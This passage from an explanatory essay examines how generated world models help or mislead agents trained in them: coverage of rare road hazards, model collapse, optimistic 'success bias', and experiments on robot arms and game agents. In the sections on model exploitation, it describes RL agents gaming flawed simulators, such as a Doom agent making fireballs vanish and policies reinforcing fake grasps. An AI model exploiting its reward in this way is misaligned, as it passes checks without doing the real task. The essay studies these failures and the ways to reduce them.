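The first improvement removes three quarters of all failures. Two thirds of the remaining failures come from the uncovered 1%, so halving the failures in covered situations again removes only about a sixth of the remainder, while halving the uncovered share from 1% to 0.5% would remove a third. A developer who tests only on new draws from the generator (degree 1) won't notice this. Between the first row and the third, the agent becomes twenty times as reliable in those tests but less than five times as reliable on the road.

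The debatable part of the formula is the assumption that f_out stays at 20% while f_in falls. Practice on situations the generator covers can help with situations it doesn't cover, as when training on ACCEL's harder terrain made simulated walkers somewhat better at stairs they had never seen. Practice could also hurt if the agent picks up habits that work only in the situations the generator covers.

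Coverage is also hard to measure. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) measures it for tabular data with a missing-mass rate, the share of real records in categories that the generator never produces. Within one column, this rate is 1 − c. It can be small even when many categories are missing, if they are all rare. The proposed repair is to retrain the generator's upper layers on real records from the missing category. Both the measurement and the repair need a complete list of categories, and the repair also needs real examples. No such list exists for road situations, although incident logs can supply part of one.

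### What oversampling can fix

Coverage isn't really all or nothing, because a generator may produce a situation but far too seldom. Let r(x) be the probability of situation x in real life, g(x) its probability in the generator, and ℓ(x) the agent's average loss there, which is never negative. Then

Σ r(x) ℓ(x) = Σ g(x) · [r(x)/g(x)] · ℓ(x) ≤ max_x [r(x)/g(x)] · Σ g(x) ℓ(x).

In words, the real loss is at most the generated loss times the largest ratio of real to generated probability. (This assumes that the agent does equally well in the generated version of a situation and the real one, which is a separate problem.)

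Suppose trucks facing the wrong way make up one in 10,000 real situations but only one in a million generated ones. The ratio of real to generated frequency is 100, so a generated loss of 0.1% guarantees only that the real loss is no more than 10%. If the developer generates more of these trucks, until they make up one in 100 scenarios, their ratio drops to 0.01. Other situations become slightly rarer in the generated set, and their ratio rises to 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. The same generated loss now guarantees a real loss of no more than about 0.101%. Oversampling a rare situation therefore barely weakens the guarantee for the others. It may be the best reason to use a generator, because a developer can't make wrong-way trucks appear more often to a real fleet.

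If g(x) is zero for a situation x that does occur, the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. The agent could fail at x every time without changing the generated loss. Reweighting can't help, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The minimax regret theorem also gives no guarantee for situations the generator can't produce.

### How rare situations drop out

A generator that learns from real data might be expected to cover at least what the data cover, but data never cover everything. An event with a probability below 1/M will appear less than once, on average, in M samples. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles has about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of never having encountered a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles. One such gap is tolerable, but if there are 1,000 different hazards that rare, the fleet's logs contain no example of about 135 of them.

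Generators also tend to favour likely outputs. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common methods of generating text from a language model select high-probability sequences, so even a perfect model would produce too much of what is common. Video models show a similar tendency. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as people falling over or making mistakes while cooking, and marked when each mishap became unavoidable. They then gave four video models the footage up to that moment and had them continue it. In one clip, a child running along a pavement has just begun to stumble. Human reviewers found that the models produced the real mishap in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the clips they could judge. Mostly the scene carried on as if nothing were wrong, even though the cause of the accident was already visible.

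Filtering removes more situations, because developers usually discard generated scenarios that look implausible, as SPHINX does with those that break the laws of physics or traffic. This is sensible as long as the filter's criteria for plausibility are broad enough. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that filtering synthetic data against an incomplete local reference removes rare kinds of data and makes them disappear faster. A filter calibrated on floods of water would probably reject a street full of molasses as a simulation error.

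### Training on the output of earlier generators

These losses can accumulate when a new generator trains on what an older one produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem famous as model collapse. The paper's simplest model has no learning errors. Each generation draws a fixed number of samples from a list of possible events, and each event's share of the samples becomes its probability in the next generation. An event that isn't drawn gets a probability of zero and can never return. The rarest events disappear first, and if the process runs for long enough, only one event is left.

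Real networks also add errors, because they may be unable to represent the true distribution or may fail to find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which favours likely sequences, so some of the loss may come from the sampling method rather than from repeated training on generated text.

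*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that, in practice, people don't throw away their old data each time they train a model. For linear models, the test error grows steadily with each generation if synthetic data replace the real data, but stays below a fairly small constant if the synthetic data are added to the real data. If only synthetic data accumulate, the error still grows without limit, though more slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that keeping the real data is less of a safeguard than this suggests. When the total amount of training data is fixed, training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally gives worse results than training on real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and the harm can be greater for larger models.

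The two results are compatible because one concerns whether the error grows forever and the other whether synthetic data does any lasting harm. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One research group called this collapse, while another took the same graph as evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic conditions, chiefly the deletion of all earlier data, but that the threat to the tails is real. They distinguish the average loss over all real data from the tail risk, which is the average loss over rare data only. The overall average can hold steady while the tail risk gets worse, and the tail risk is what matters for edge cases.

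Newer work suggests that even counting the rare cases can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each round's training set mixed fresh real pictures with the previous generator's output, some of it disturbed by random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had made other items look enough like bags to be counted as bags, and had made actual bags less typical. A developer who counts floods in a generator's output could be falsely reassured in the same way if many of them only just qualify as floods.

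I would guess that outright collapse is the lesser worry for a driving company, since it is unlikely to delete its logs. But keeping the logs preserves only the rare situations they already contain.

### Data from outside the fleet

The case for generators starts with the fact that a generator and an agent have different training data. An elephant on the road is outside Waymo's driving logs but well within the range of the videos used to train Genie 3, which is why Waymo started from general video. The generator can simulate the elephant without going beyond its own training data, as long as that data covers more than the car's.

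Some of Waymo's published scenes do seem to go beyond the generator's training data. One shows a snow-covered street lined with palm trees in a tropical city. Others include a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. There may be no video of that snowy street anywhere, but there is plenty of video of palm trees and of snow. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models may already contain so many basic concepts that many new things are closer to unseen combinations than to entirely unseen concepts. If that holds for road scenes, a generator that is good at recombining what it has seen could cover much of the long tail of rare situations.

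People and physics equations can supply information that a generator's training data lack. A safety engineer who reads one incident report can describe the incident in a prompt and vary the details many times, whereas a network learning from recorded drives might need many examples before it could produce the incident unaided. A physics engine computes motion from equations, so it can simulate a liquid that no camera has filmed, provided somebody enters the liquid's viscosity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, agree that models with built-in physics extrapolate better in principle. However, these models need assumptions about contact, friction and materials that are hard to work out from images alone.

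### A robot study in which generated data helped

Generated data can be useful even when the generator has seen nothing that the agent hasn't. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained policies for simulated robot arms to imitate demonstrations, typically 200 per task. They measured how often a policy succeeded in a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in k attempts from the same starting position. They call the second measure coverage, but it describes the policy's chances of success from each start, not the kinds of situation that a generator produces.

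If q is the chance of success from a given start, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time from one start and 20% from another. Its average success rate is 40%, and its average chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 95%. With more training, it might reach 95% from the first start and zero from the second. The single-attempt average would rise to 47.5%, but the ten-attempt figure would fall to 50%. Sun and colleagues found that late in training, their policies' single-attempt success kept improving or held steady while ten-attempt success declined, because the policies were overfitting (fitting the particular demonstrations too closely). Two policies trained on separate sets of demonstrations at first grew more alike, then less alike.

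To fix this, they trained a second network on the same demonstrations to generate new pairs of observation and action. Because a generator can overfit too, they tracked when its actions first became closer to the training demonstrations than to held-out ones. They sampled from the version saved at that point and the next four, then trained the policy on equal amounts of real and generated data. Ten-attempt success no longer collapsed late in training, and single-attempt success stayed the same or improved. On a three-piece assembly task with 500 demonstrations, ten-attempt success reached roughly 80%, compared with less than 10% without generated data. Reinforcement learning then raised that policy's success rate to over 80%, while the policy trained without generated data stayed near zero.

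Any single version of the generator from the same stretch of training worked about as well. That comparison doesn't show how much harm a badly overfitted generator would do. The test positions were newly drawn from the same simulator as the demonstrations, so the result is at degree 1. The generator had no extra information about the world, so it presumably helped by filling the gaps between demonstrations, which made the demonstrations harder to memorise. In the coverage formula, this lowers f_in and leaves c unchanged.

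### New combinations, new parts and new rules

People who say that a generator can go beyond its training data may mean that it can combine familiar parts in a new way, produce a part it has never seen, or work out how something behaves under unfamiliar rules. Generating snow on palm trees, for example, requires only the first ability. The evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

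In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the first two directly. They trained small diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, on pictures of simple shapes. They drew the pictures themselves, so they knew exactly what the training data did and didn't contain.

Models trained on three quarters of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours got all the remaining pairings right. For a fixed number of training images, accuracy rose only when the images covered more pairings. Accuracy on new pairings seemed to depend on how many colours each shape had appeared in. It was around 40% with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. This is encouraging for large generators, whose training data can't cover three quarters of all combinations of weather, objects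 and places but may well show each object in half a dozen settings.

Number and shape were harder to combine. When the models had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right in only 10% of new combinations, even after training on three quarters of all combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds that recombination gets worse as more combinations are missing from training, and that spatial relations are the hardest, followed by counting and then attributes such as colour. Much of what makes a road scene dangerous is spatial, such as a truck facing the wrong way in its lane.

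The models did much worse on new parts. The table gives Sethi and colleagues' results, averaged over several training runs, for values the models hadn't trained on.

| Property | Range in training | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre, on each axis | 97.4% | 29.7% |
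| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | not applicable | 52.5% |

The averages slightly overstate how well the models extrapolate, since much of the success came from values just outside the training range. Circles came out correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27. Results for rotation varied between training runs. Four of ten runs handled every angle, and three went badly wrong near the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no real difference. A model with about fourteen times as many parameters did better on average at position and number, but not at size or rotation. An unfamiliar value for one property could also cause errors in properties whose values were familiar. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a position outside the training range, one model drew the right shape only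 32% of the time, although it had drawn the same shapes perfectly elsewhere.

These models are tiny and the pictures very simple, and a model trained on much of the world's video covers far wider ranges. Still, a bigger circle is about the smallest possible departure from the training data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* reports that its method sometimes finds parts that look new, but it produces them by interpolating between known ones.

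The evidence that generators can produce new rules of behaviour is even weaker, because video models have trouble with existing rules. *The Flip Test* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical scenes that should end in opposite ways. No model got both endings right in more than 5.3% of simulated pairs, while guessing would give 25%. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that models cope better with a single physical law than with several in a row, where the outcome of one becomes the starting point of the next. Accidents usually involve such a sequence. A survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), cites work by Kang and colleagues in which larger video models became perfect on familiar cases but still failed on unfamiliar ones, apparently because they imitated similar cases and had not learned the rule.

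A prompt doesn't necessarily make up for this. In *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), models struggled with unconventional and impossible interactions between objects even when the prompt described the outcome. So a generator could probably put molasses in a street, because brown liquid and streets are both familiar. It's much more doubtful that the molasses would hold a car the way real molasses does, and a physics engine looks like the better tool for that part.

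### Somebody still has to think of the prompt

Peddi and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the video models' prompts. A language model that accepts images was given only the footage up to the point of no return and wrote down what was about to go wrong. The warning raised the share of clips with the right mishap from 14.0% to 62.2% for Wan-2.7, the best of the four models. Evidently Wan-2.7 could render most of these accidents, but it rarely did so without the warning. The others gained much less. Wan-VACE went from 6.8% to 19.4%, Cosmos3-Super from 10.0% to 16.2%, and PixVerse from 8.3% to 9.3%. With the warning, reviewers also judged only 8% of Wan-VACE's clips physically plausible, down from 21%.

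The language model had an advantage here because the footage already showed the child stumbling. A developer preparing a car for the unexpected has no such footage. In 1918, the year before Boston's molasses flood, an engineer with a perfect world model could have simulated a street full of molasses, but would have had no reason to request it.

A program can write some of the prompts. It could fill in "a street flooded with ___" from a list of liquids and reach molasses without anyone having considered it. But somebody has to write the template, and the combinations multiply quickly. With one object per prompt, 1,000 objects, 100 actions and 100 places give ten million prompts. The developer must then choose among these scenarios, using scores that depend on how the agent performs in scenes that the video model may simulate incorrectly. A language model can propose prompts more selectively,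 and its training text describes many accidents that nobody filmed. It also tends to produce likely outputs, though, so part of the coverage problem moves from the video model to the language model.

A situation counts as covered only if the prompt writer thinks of it and the generator renders it properly. The agent in the earlier example fails in 0.1% of covered situations and 20% of the others, with coverage at 99%. If a prompt writer thinks of half of the missing situations and the generator renders 60% of those properly, coverage rises to 99.3%. The total failure rate falls from 0.30% to 0.24%, and more than half of the remaining failures still come from uncovered situations.

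## What happens when the generated world behaves wrongly?

A self-driving car that was never trained on floods, which is a failure of coverage, may still slow down when it meets one, because slowing down is a sensible response to most strange things on a road. If the car was instead trained on thousands of simulated floods in which the water did no damage, which is a failure of fidelity, it will probably drive in.

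False scenarios can do more harm than missing ones. The earlier agent fails in 0.1% of covered situations and 20% of uncovered ones. Suppose the generator simulates 98.5% of real situations properly, omits 1%, and gets the behaviour wrong in the other 0.5%. If practice on the false scenarios teaches habits that fail 60% of the time in reality, the total failure rate is about 0.60%. If the developer deletes those scenarios, the agent fails in 20% of the situations they misrepresented, and the total drops to about 0.40%. Oversampling works well for rare scenarios that are accurate, but with false ones it only gives the agent more practice at the wrong behaviour.

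A learned world model is most likely to be wrong about rare events because it has the least data on them. When a model estimates from n examples how often something happens, such as a car skidding on a certain surface, its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If one situation is 10,000 times rarer than another, the error is about 100 times as large. Footage of ordinary driving reduces some of this gap, since it also shows water and tyres. Actions missing from the data are a harder problem. If every car in a fleet's logs stopped at the water's edge, the logs would contain no example of a car driving in, even if they covered a thousand floods.

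### Missed grasps that look like successes

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared generated worlds with the real one. They filmed robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, around 40% of which fail. They then gave seven world models the first image of an episode and the exact actions that followed, and compared the generated video with the film.

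In one episode, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows the gripper holding it. In another, the generated arm follows nearly the right path but leaves a drawer open that the real robot closed.

The models reproduced the robot arm's position much more accurately than the positions of objects. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model had this gap on every kind of hardware, probably because the recorded actions almost completely determine the arm's path, whereas an object's path depends on contact and friction.

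All the models also got worse as episodes went on, because each one builds new frames on its own earlier frames. The table gives results for the five models that Duan and colleagues tested on the AgiBot G2. The outcome score is the average share of statements true in reality, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", that are also true in the generated video. The overall score averages this with scores for position and appearance.

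| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole episode | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |

These scores count errors in both directions, so we can't tell from them how many were failures shown as successes. The test was also fairly easy for the models. Duan and colleagues had trained them on 1,779 episodes of the same four tasks on the same robot, and about 20% of the attempts in those episodes failed, so missed grasps weren't unusual in the training data. On a second robot, whose training data were less like the test, GE-Sim 2.0's score for placing the arm correctly from every camera angle fell from 97.5 to 64.1. Duan and colleagues point out that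 this comparison isn't controlled, but a flooded street presumably differs even more from a driving model's usual data.

Visual realism does little to ensure that a generated world behaves correctly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful world model, since a convincing video can break the laws of motion in ways that ruin a robot's control.

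### Training data in which nearly everything works

Researchers mostly blame the optimism on the training data. People record robot demonstrations for other robots to imitate, so they mostly record successes. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found that world models have particular trouble with near-misses, in which a gripper closes slightly to one side of the object. A model trained on thousands of examples in which a closing gripper nearly always lifts the object will tend to show a lift even when the gripper misses. *WorldGuide* (2026) calls this tendency "success bias" and counters it by training on matched pairs of successful and failed attempts.

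The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 50 short clips of a real robot handling objects in two versions of the same world model. The robot had succeeded in 30 clips and failed in 20. The version trained on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. The other version, which had also trained on the robot's own attempts, including the bad ones, showed only one failure as a success. It erred slightly more in the other direction, showing four of the 30 successes as failures, compared with two for the first version.

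These error rates limit what an agent can learn. If an agent's real success rate is p, then in the first version it appears to succeed at a rate of

0.93p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.38p,

so even an agent that always fails seems to succeed 55% of the time. In the second version the apparent rate is 0.05 + 0.82p. A real improvement now moves the score more than twice as far, which makes it much easier to detect.

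Driving data probably have a similar bias. A competent fleet's logs contain many cases of hard braking that ended in a safe stop and very few that ended in a crash.

### How reinforcement learning exploits the errors

The formula above assumes that the agent's failures are typical. Training makes them atypical, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, including failures that look like successes. Researchers call this model exploitation. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form of reinforcement learning that makes the process easy to follow.

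1. The policy attempts a task eight times from the same starting image inside the world model, with some random variation in its actions.
2. A vision-language model watches each generated video and gives it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Suppose two attempts really would have succeeded. In two more, the gripper closes beside the object, but the world model shows the object rising with it. The other four fail visibly.
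4. The algorithm gives attempt k the weight (r_k − μ)/σ, where r_k is its reward and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. All four apparent successes get a weight of about +0.94, and the failures get −0.94.
5. The update makes the actions in the positively weighted attempts more probable. The false successes count for exactly as much as the real ones.
6. In the next round the policy tries more grasps of both kinds. If the world model shows the false grasp as a success every time, while a proper grasp sometimes slips, the false one gradually wins.
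7. On the real robot, the gripper closes on air.

The process can reinforce itself. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that are less and less like the world model's training data, where the model makes more errors for the policy to exploit.

The classic example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained a small network, the world model, to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The world model learned from 10,000 games played at random. A second network, the agent, then learned to play entirely inside the imitation, scored by how long it survived. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed, and neither trick is possible in Doom. The agent could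 read the world model's internal state as well as its output. Most robot policies today see only the generated pictures, which probably makes such tricks harder to find.

### Real robots that trained in video world models

Robots have learned useful things in generated video despite exploitation. The table gives average success rates on physical robots before and after reinforcement learning in a world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two arms on three tasks each, such as putting bread into a toaster and folding a towel. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model to improve a policy first trained by imitation.

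| Study | Physical test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | AgileX Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | WidowX arm, four tasks | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | four tasks | 43.4% | 75.1% |

These results are degree 4, meaning the tests used real situations of a known type. The gains are large, but some of them may come from the real recordings that went into the world model. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the policy improved by 39.2 percentage points, of which 11.6 came from the generated attempts and the rest from training on the robot's successful real attempts.

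Safeguards against false dynamics made a clear difference. On Jiang and colleagues' two arms, an earlier method that simply treated the world model as a simulator reached 64.5% and 18.9%. Their training curves also showed exploitation, or something close to it. When a conventional simulator stood in for reality, success inside the world model kept rising while success in the simulator lagged behind.

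None of these tests involved a rare or dangerous event. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found only four that follow a prediction through to the robot's action, and concluded that nobody can yet answer the question in its title.

A world model can also be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Google DeepMind's Veo simulator, for example, has agreed fairly well with real trials when used to compare finished policies. But Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator that ranks policies well may still be unsafe to train in. During training, a policy can adapt to the simulator's mistakes, which a finished policy hasn't done.

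### What reduces the damage

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. They trained an agent at each of several temperatures, then had each agent play the actual game 100 times. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
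| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than one that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. At 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so there was nothing to learn. At higher temperatures the monsters shot fireballs again, and tricks that relied on one exact response from the game became unreliable because the response varied. Beyond 1.15 the generated game became too hard to learn from. Adding randomness also can't correct a consistent error. If a model shows every near-miss as a successful grasp, making the near-misses noisier won't help much.

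**Penalties for uncertainty.** A developer can train several world models on the same data and let the agent act in all of them. The models should agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are scarce. Reducing the reward in proportion to their disagreement discourages the agent from relying on guesses. Ha and Schmidhuber judged that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem. One reason is that models trained on the same success-heavy data can agree on the same mistake. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a related method to video models, in which a separate network estimates how reliable each generated attempt is and unreliable attempts count for less in training. It beat existing methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, but its hand-designed signs of unreliability may miss some kinds of error.

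The models will disagree most about rare events, so a penalty based on their disagreement removes much of the practice with edge cases that the developer built the generator to provide.

If each step has a 1% chance of an error that changes the outcome, a 40-step rollout has a 33% chance of containing at least one such error, and a ten-step rollout has about a 10% chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore started some rollouts from recorded moments just before the policy typically failed, so that the model had to predict only the decisive part. Removing this feature lowered average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks modestly, from 82.5% to 79.7%. The method suits driving, where a developer could start a second or two before a recorded near-collision, but it requires such a recording.

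A physics engine won't lift an object that the gripper never touched. Its errors are also easier to inspect, because an engineer can look up the friction coefficient and change it. But Sharma and colleagues found that training in their video model worked better than training in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator of the same robot. The policy trained in the video model averaged 67.5% success on the four real tasks, against 45% for the SIMPLER policy, which did better only at closing a drawer. The SIMPLER policy had trained in digital copies of the test scenes, while the other policy had not trained on the test tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physics, because the pictures and the rewards differed too. Using a physics engine for the motion and a learned model for the pictures might combine their strengths.

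**Fresh real data** has the best evidence behind it. In Guo and colleagues' replay test, data from the robot's own attempts cut the false successes from 11 to one. Jiang and colleagues found that the gain depends on which policy supplies the data. With 1,500 attempts by the original policy in the world model's training set, average success on the two groups of LIBERO tasks was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy raised it to 77.5%, whereas adding 1,000 by the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The partly trained policy makes new kinds of mistake, and its attempts give the world model examples of how those mistakes turn out. Liu and colleagues did two rounds of data collection and retraining on a real robot. Success on their two tasks rose by 23.4 and 13.3 points in the first round, and by about another 13 points on each in the second.

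The method depends on the agent failing in real life, which is practical for a robot that can drop a banana fifty times in an afternoon but not for a car that would have to drive into fifty floods. The remedy that works best on a tabletop is therefore the hardest to use for dangerous events. Test tracks and deliberately wrecked vehicles could supply some of the missing data, but they would be expensive.

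### When an inaccurate world is good enough

Agents sometimes perform better when their training world doesn't exactly match the one they face later. In January 2025, MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* described experiments with Atari games by Serena Bono, Spandan Madan and colleagues. They made the games less predictable, for example by having the ghosts in Pac-Man sometimes jump to random squares. Agents trained on the ordinary game played the unpredictable version better than agents trained on the unpredictable version. The result also held when the ghosts moved normally but favoured up and down over left and right. The researchers call this the indoor training effect, by analogy with learning tennis strokes indoors, away from the wind.

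Whether noise in training helps seems to depend on what the agents explore. When both kinds of agent had visited much the same parts of the game, the one trained with less noise did better, perhaps because it could learn the rules without interference. When they had explored different parts, the agent trained with noise tended to do better. In Bono's analogy, a tennis player who has used only a forehand indoors will struggle outdoors if the wind makes a backhand necessary.

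This is consistent with Ha and Schmidhuber's finding that extra randomness helped, because their agent trained in a flawed imitation, where randomness made the flaws harder to exploit. The Atari agents trained in the game's own software, which had no such flaws. A simplified world can evidently be good practice if it still requires the right skills. The harmless flood does not, because it never gives the car a reason to stop.

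Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPERTGEN*, started from flawed demonstrations instead of a flawed world. For one set of tasks, in which a robot fits parts tightly together, they made the demonstrations by having a program take finished assemblies apart in simulation and playing the recordings backwards. The reversed motions were flawed because pushing a peg into a hole involves different contact forces from pulling it out. Policies learned to imitate these recordings, and reinforcement learning in a physics simulator then steered them towards the imitated movements that worked, with a reward only for finishing the task. The policies succeeded in about 91% of simulated assemblies.

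In a more controlled test, Xu and colleagues raised the friction of a drawer from 0.2 to 0.5 after making the demonstrations. The policy that imitated the demonstrations opened the stiffer drawer in 31.4% of attempts, while the policy refined by reinforcement learning opened it in 99.2%. The refinement also improved results on real robots, a degree 4 result. Robots that learned from 20,000 demonstrations by the refined policies opened a real drawer in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for robots that learned from the same number of demonstrations by the original scripts. Both groups lifted a banana, which needs less delicate contact, in 80% of trials.

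Reinforcement learning could make up for flaws in the demonstrations because its simulator had the right friction. A policy that grips too weakly to open the simulated stiff drawer earns no reward, so training changes it. If the simulator's friction had been wrong, the same training would have fitted the policy to that error. Xu and colleagues also note that very poor demonstrations would limit the result, because the method mostly selects among movements the policy has already learned to imitate. A developer can therefore tolerate rough examples of how to behave in a flood more easily than a rough simulation of the water.

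## Do robots and game-playing agents trained in generated scenes cope with new ones?

Physics engines simulate solid objects on a table much better than floodwater, so tabletop robots are a good place to look for evidence that training in generated scenes carries over to new ones. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, trained a robot policy on between 1 and 100 generated scenes, then tested it on new scenes from the same generator, objects from two other sources, scenes built by hand, and a real arm.

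The experiment started with a version of π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera picture and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It had learned by imitating BridgeV2, a set of recordings of real robots, more than 70% of which show a robot picking something up and putting it down. Every task in the experiment was also of this kind, such as putting a banana on a plate while ignoring a fork and a napkin.

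The language model GPT-4o turned a task description into a scene layout. The generator EmbodiedGen then made a picture of each object from its description and a 3D model from the picture. GPT-4o checked the results, and the system retried any that failed. The 100 scenes contained 516 different objects. Each scene took about 47 minutes to generate, and 85% needed no human repair. A conventional physics simulator supplied the motion, so the scenes had none of the false grasps that video world models produce.

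During training, the policy earned a reward only if the object ended up touching its target without touching the table or the robot. Every run also varied the lighting, the camera and the starting positions, so the number of scenes affected only the variety of objects and backgrounds. Choi and colleagues made three random splits of the 100 scenes into halves. For each split, they trained policies on between 1 and 50 scenes from one half and tested them on the other half, with 100 attempts per scene.

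| Training scenes | Success on training scenes | Success on unseen scenes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

The gap between success on training scenes and on unseen scenes nearly disappeared, because success on unseen scenes rose by 24.7 points and success on training scenes fell by 13.8. The starting policy's success rate on unseen scenes was only 9.6%, so practice in one generated scene improved that rate more than the next 49 scenes combined.

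These are mostly degree 1 results. The scene list includes two scenes in which a ceramic teapot goes on a tray and two in which a cucumber goes into a metal colander, so a policy could be tested on an "unseen" scene after training on a similar one.

Going from 25 to 50 scenes added only 0.3 points, and policies trained on all 100 did no better. Variety may still help beyond 25 scenes, because Choi and colleagues gave every run the same computing budget, so a policy with 50 scenes practised each of them a fiftieth as much as a policy with one. The falling success on training scenes suggests that the policy with 50 ran short of practice. A policy is unlikely to do much better on unseen scenes than on the ones it has practised, and at 50 scenes closing the gap between them would have added only 2.6 points. A larger budget might raise success on both.

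### Objects from other sources

Success levelled off at a lower rate on scenes from other sources. Choi and colleagues built 25 scenes from objects made by a different generator, Hunyuan3D-2.1, and 18 from Google's 3D scans of household objects. They also used three hand-made scenes from the SIMPLER simulator and, for comparison, trained one policy on those three alone.

| Test scenes | Starting policy | Trained on 3 hand-made scenes | Trained on 1 generated scene | Trained on many generated scenes |
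|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator, unseen | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.2% | 77.9% (50 scenes) |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects | 10.2% | 38.4% | 42.7% | 63.3% (50 scenes) |
| Google scans | 12.1% | 35.2% | 42.3% | 62.7% (25 scenes) |
| Hand-made | 23.7% | 96.7% | 36.1% | 74.3% (100 scenes) |

After training on 50 scenes, success on the Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects was still 17.2 points below success on the training scenes. Success dropped 2.6 points on new scenes from the same generator, and another 14.6 points when the objects came from Hunyuan3D-2.1. Doubling the number of training scenes to 100, all from the same generator, did not make up for the lack of a second one. Success stayed about the same on the Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects and fell slightly on the Google scans.

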